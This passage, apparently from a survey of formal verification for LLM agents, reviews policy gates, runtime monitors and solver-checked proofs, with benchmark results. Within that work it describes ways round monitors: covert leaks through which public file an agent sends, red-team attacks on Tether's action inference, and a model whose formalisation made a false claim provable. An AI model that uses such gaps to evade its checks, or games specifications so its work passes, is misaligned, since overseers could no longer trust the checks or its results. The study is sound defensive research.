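The gate can therefore allow a command at first but block the same command after the agent copies the private file into the report.

A vehicle at speed 3 can't stop at once, but an agent usually can, so no safe state is losing here. That changes if a separate program uploads the report to an outside server every night. The upload bypasses the gate, so a leak is inevitable once r = 1. SafeWin then removes the two states with r = 1, and the gate has to block the copy instead of waiting to block an outgoing call.

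The proof shows that no sequence of allowed calls reaches x = 1, whatever text the model produces. This holds even if the model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page (a *prompt injection*). The proof doesn't cover what the model will attempt or whether it will finish the task.

The proof also covers only the flows that the bits record. If the designer leaves out c, the agent can read the private file and send its contents out in its own words without sending any file marked private. Including c prevents this but also blocks harmless messages. Even with c, an agent that has read the private file and may still send any one of eight public files can reveal three bits of information by which one it sends. Blocking every outside call after the agent has read private data would prevent this too, but would make the agent even less useful.

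*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from existing agent-security benchmarks, that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express. For example, if the log omitted copies, r would stay at 0.

### Systems that enforce rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a transfer above a set amount. In later languages, rules can also depend on earlier events. A policy in *Sapien* (2026) is a regular expression over whole sequences of calls. A language-model classifier evaluates any conditions that need judgement, and no proof covers those conditions. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks which events influenced which others, even across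 several agents.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the file game. The tool runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system, monitors the system calls and holds back network requests. From these it infers abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload", and it makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action. Labels such as "public" and "secret" follow the data from file to file. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the tool treats the data as having moved, even if it didn't.

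The policy for the tests has 24 rules. A language model wrote proofs that it guarantees seven properties for action sequences of any length, and Lean checked them. One property is that secret data never enters the agent's context. The tests then replayed recorded runs of coding agents, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in the coding tool Claude Code:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
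|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because it covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and the developers had refined the policy on benchmark runs. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without reading the content, for example when an agent puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. No formal monitor catches those. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine. The bit c causes these alarms because such a command opens secret files whether or not the agent uses them.

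The Lean proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't show whether Tether infers the right ones. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference by generating random workflows and by asking another model to break in. The attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third, after the developers fixed gaps such as overlooking hard links (second names for the same file).

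### Who writes the rules?

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and several systems use a language model to translate them into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates agent instructions into Cedar, an existing policy language. The resulting rules cover substantially more of a medical benchmark's written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did.

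*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often such translations fail. In one case, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. An agent under this rule could never use a tool, so it would be safe but useless, like the vehicle that never moves. Simple checks against the list of tools, without a prover or solver, repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

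With the surviving rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. In a banking test with planted instructions, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent redirected a payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows. The gate also lowered the success rate on ordinary banking tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%.

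*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans as well as calls. The agent first writes a plan as a small state machine, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it follows the rules. If the proof fails, the planner gets the reason and tries again. A plan check can cover duties that a gate can't enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it. A second component still checks each call, because the agent may depart from its plan.

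On 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA had no violations, while the best competing result was 93% of tasks without a violation. We should expect zero because the monitor blocks anything that breaks the formulas used to count violations, so the success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56% for the best alternative, apparently because the plan includes what to do after a blocked call. With plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. Writing the rules took a few hours per domain with a model's help, and He and colleagues still had to correct some rules while auditing the results.

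*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) presents the design closest to CEGIS. A language model writes a guard function and a contract stating what the function must guarantee. A program verifier then either proves that the function meets the contract or sends a counterexample or error back to the model. At run time, though, another language-model component reads the agent's data and fills in the guard's arguments. If that component labels an outside address as internal, the guard will let the file through even though its proof is correct.

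### Language models as the learner

In VeriGuard the language model has the learner's role, and the same arrangement works for certificates. Imagine asking a model to certify the vehicle that always brakes fully. It might notice that the required distances at speeds 0 to 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and propose

B(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

On the grid this is a valid certificate. With real numbers, a solver rejects it at d = −0.1 and v = 0.5, where the vehicle has crashed but B is 0.025. The model might then try the textbook stopping distance. Full braking against the largest push slows the vehicle by 1 per step, which gives

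B(d, v) = d − v²/2.

The solver accepts this guess, which requires a distance of 4.5 instead of 3 at speed 3. The guess marks fewer states as safe than it could, but every state it marks is safe. As with gradient training, a bad guess only wastes time, because the solver never uses the model's reasons. Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates when writing proofs of software, because the checker rejects an invalid proof.

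This argument fails if the checker is another language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to criticise it.

*BarrierBench* (2025) uses this loop for barrier certificates. The model proposes both the form of the function and its coefficients, so the designer doesn't have to choose a template in advance. *LLM2Cert* (2026) similarly has a model write certificates, which SMT solvers and Lean then check.

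Researchers have studied loop invariants for longer. According to *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), an earlier system called LEMUR solved 107 of 133 standard problems by having a model propose invariants and a verifier check them. The newer system adds the solver's counterexample to the next prompt, but most of its improvement came from using models trained to reason. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many samples before one is correct. Better feedback may help. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) has the model explain why its invariant is sufficient, then points to the step that fails. Still, nothing ensures that a language model's next proposal will be consistent with earlier counterexamples, so the propose-and-check process is no more guaranteed to end than it is with gradient training.

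By late 2026 the approach worked on real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone could review, so trust has to rest on the checker and the statements it checks.

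In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal in 6.5 million lines of Lean. People must still trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that the proofs rest on. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

An untrusted proposer is harmless only while it can't change what is being checked. If it could edit the braking model, it could set the largest push to 0, so the vehicle would never leave (7, 0) and every policy would pass. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a real case in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. It declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an agent whose formal statements compiled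 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to powerful AI systems in general. This would require three components: a world model that describes what the system's outputs would cause, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violation. Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing and compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%.

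When the proposal appeared, an obvious objection was that proofs took too much effort to produce. The 2026 results weaken that objection considerably, at least for software. Tolmach and Klaus, who work in software verification, argue that the bottleneck is now specifications and models. These are also the parts of the proposal most open to doubt.

A specification such as "never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest writing definitions for particular settings, or using several specifications at once so that the guarantee doesn't depend on one wording. However, those specifications can all omit the same thing.

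The world model is even harder to get right. The proposal ranks approaches from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. For systems that deal with people or economies, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write an accurate model by hand, and suggest that AI could write models for experts to audit. An audit can miss errors, as the unfaithful translations above suggest. They also recommend including more possibilities than can occur, where feasible. But a model that includes too many can leave no policy that can be proved safe. If the push in the braking example could reach 3, it would overpower full braking, and the winning region would be empty.

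The file gate avoids most of this difficulty. It needs no assumptions about what a web page contains or how a user replies, because every leak the rule forbids has to pass through a call that the gate can block. This brings it close to level 5. The harm from a misleading message, however, depends on how the reader understands it, so a verifier would need a model of the reader to rule it out.
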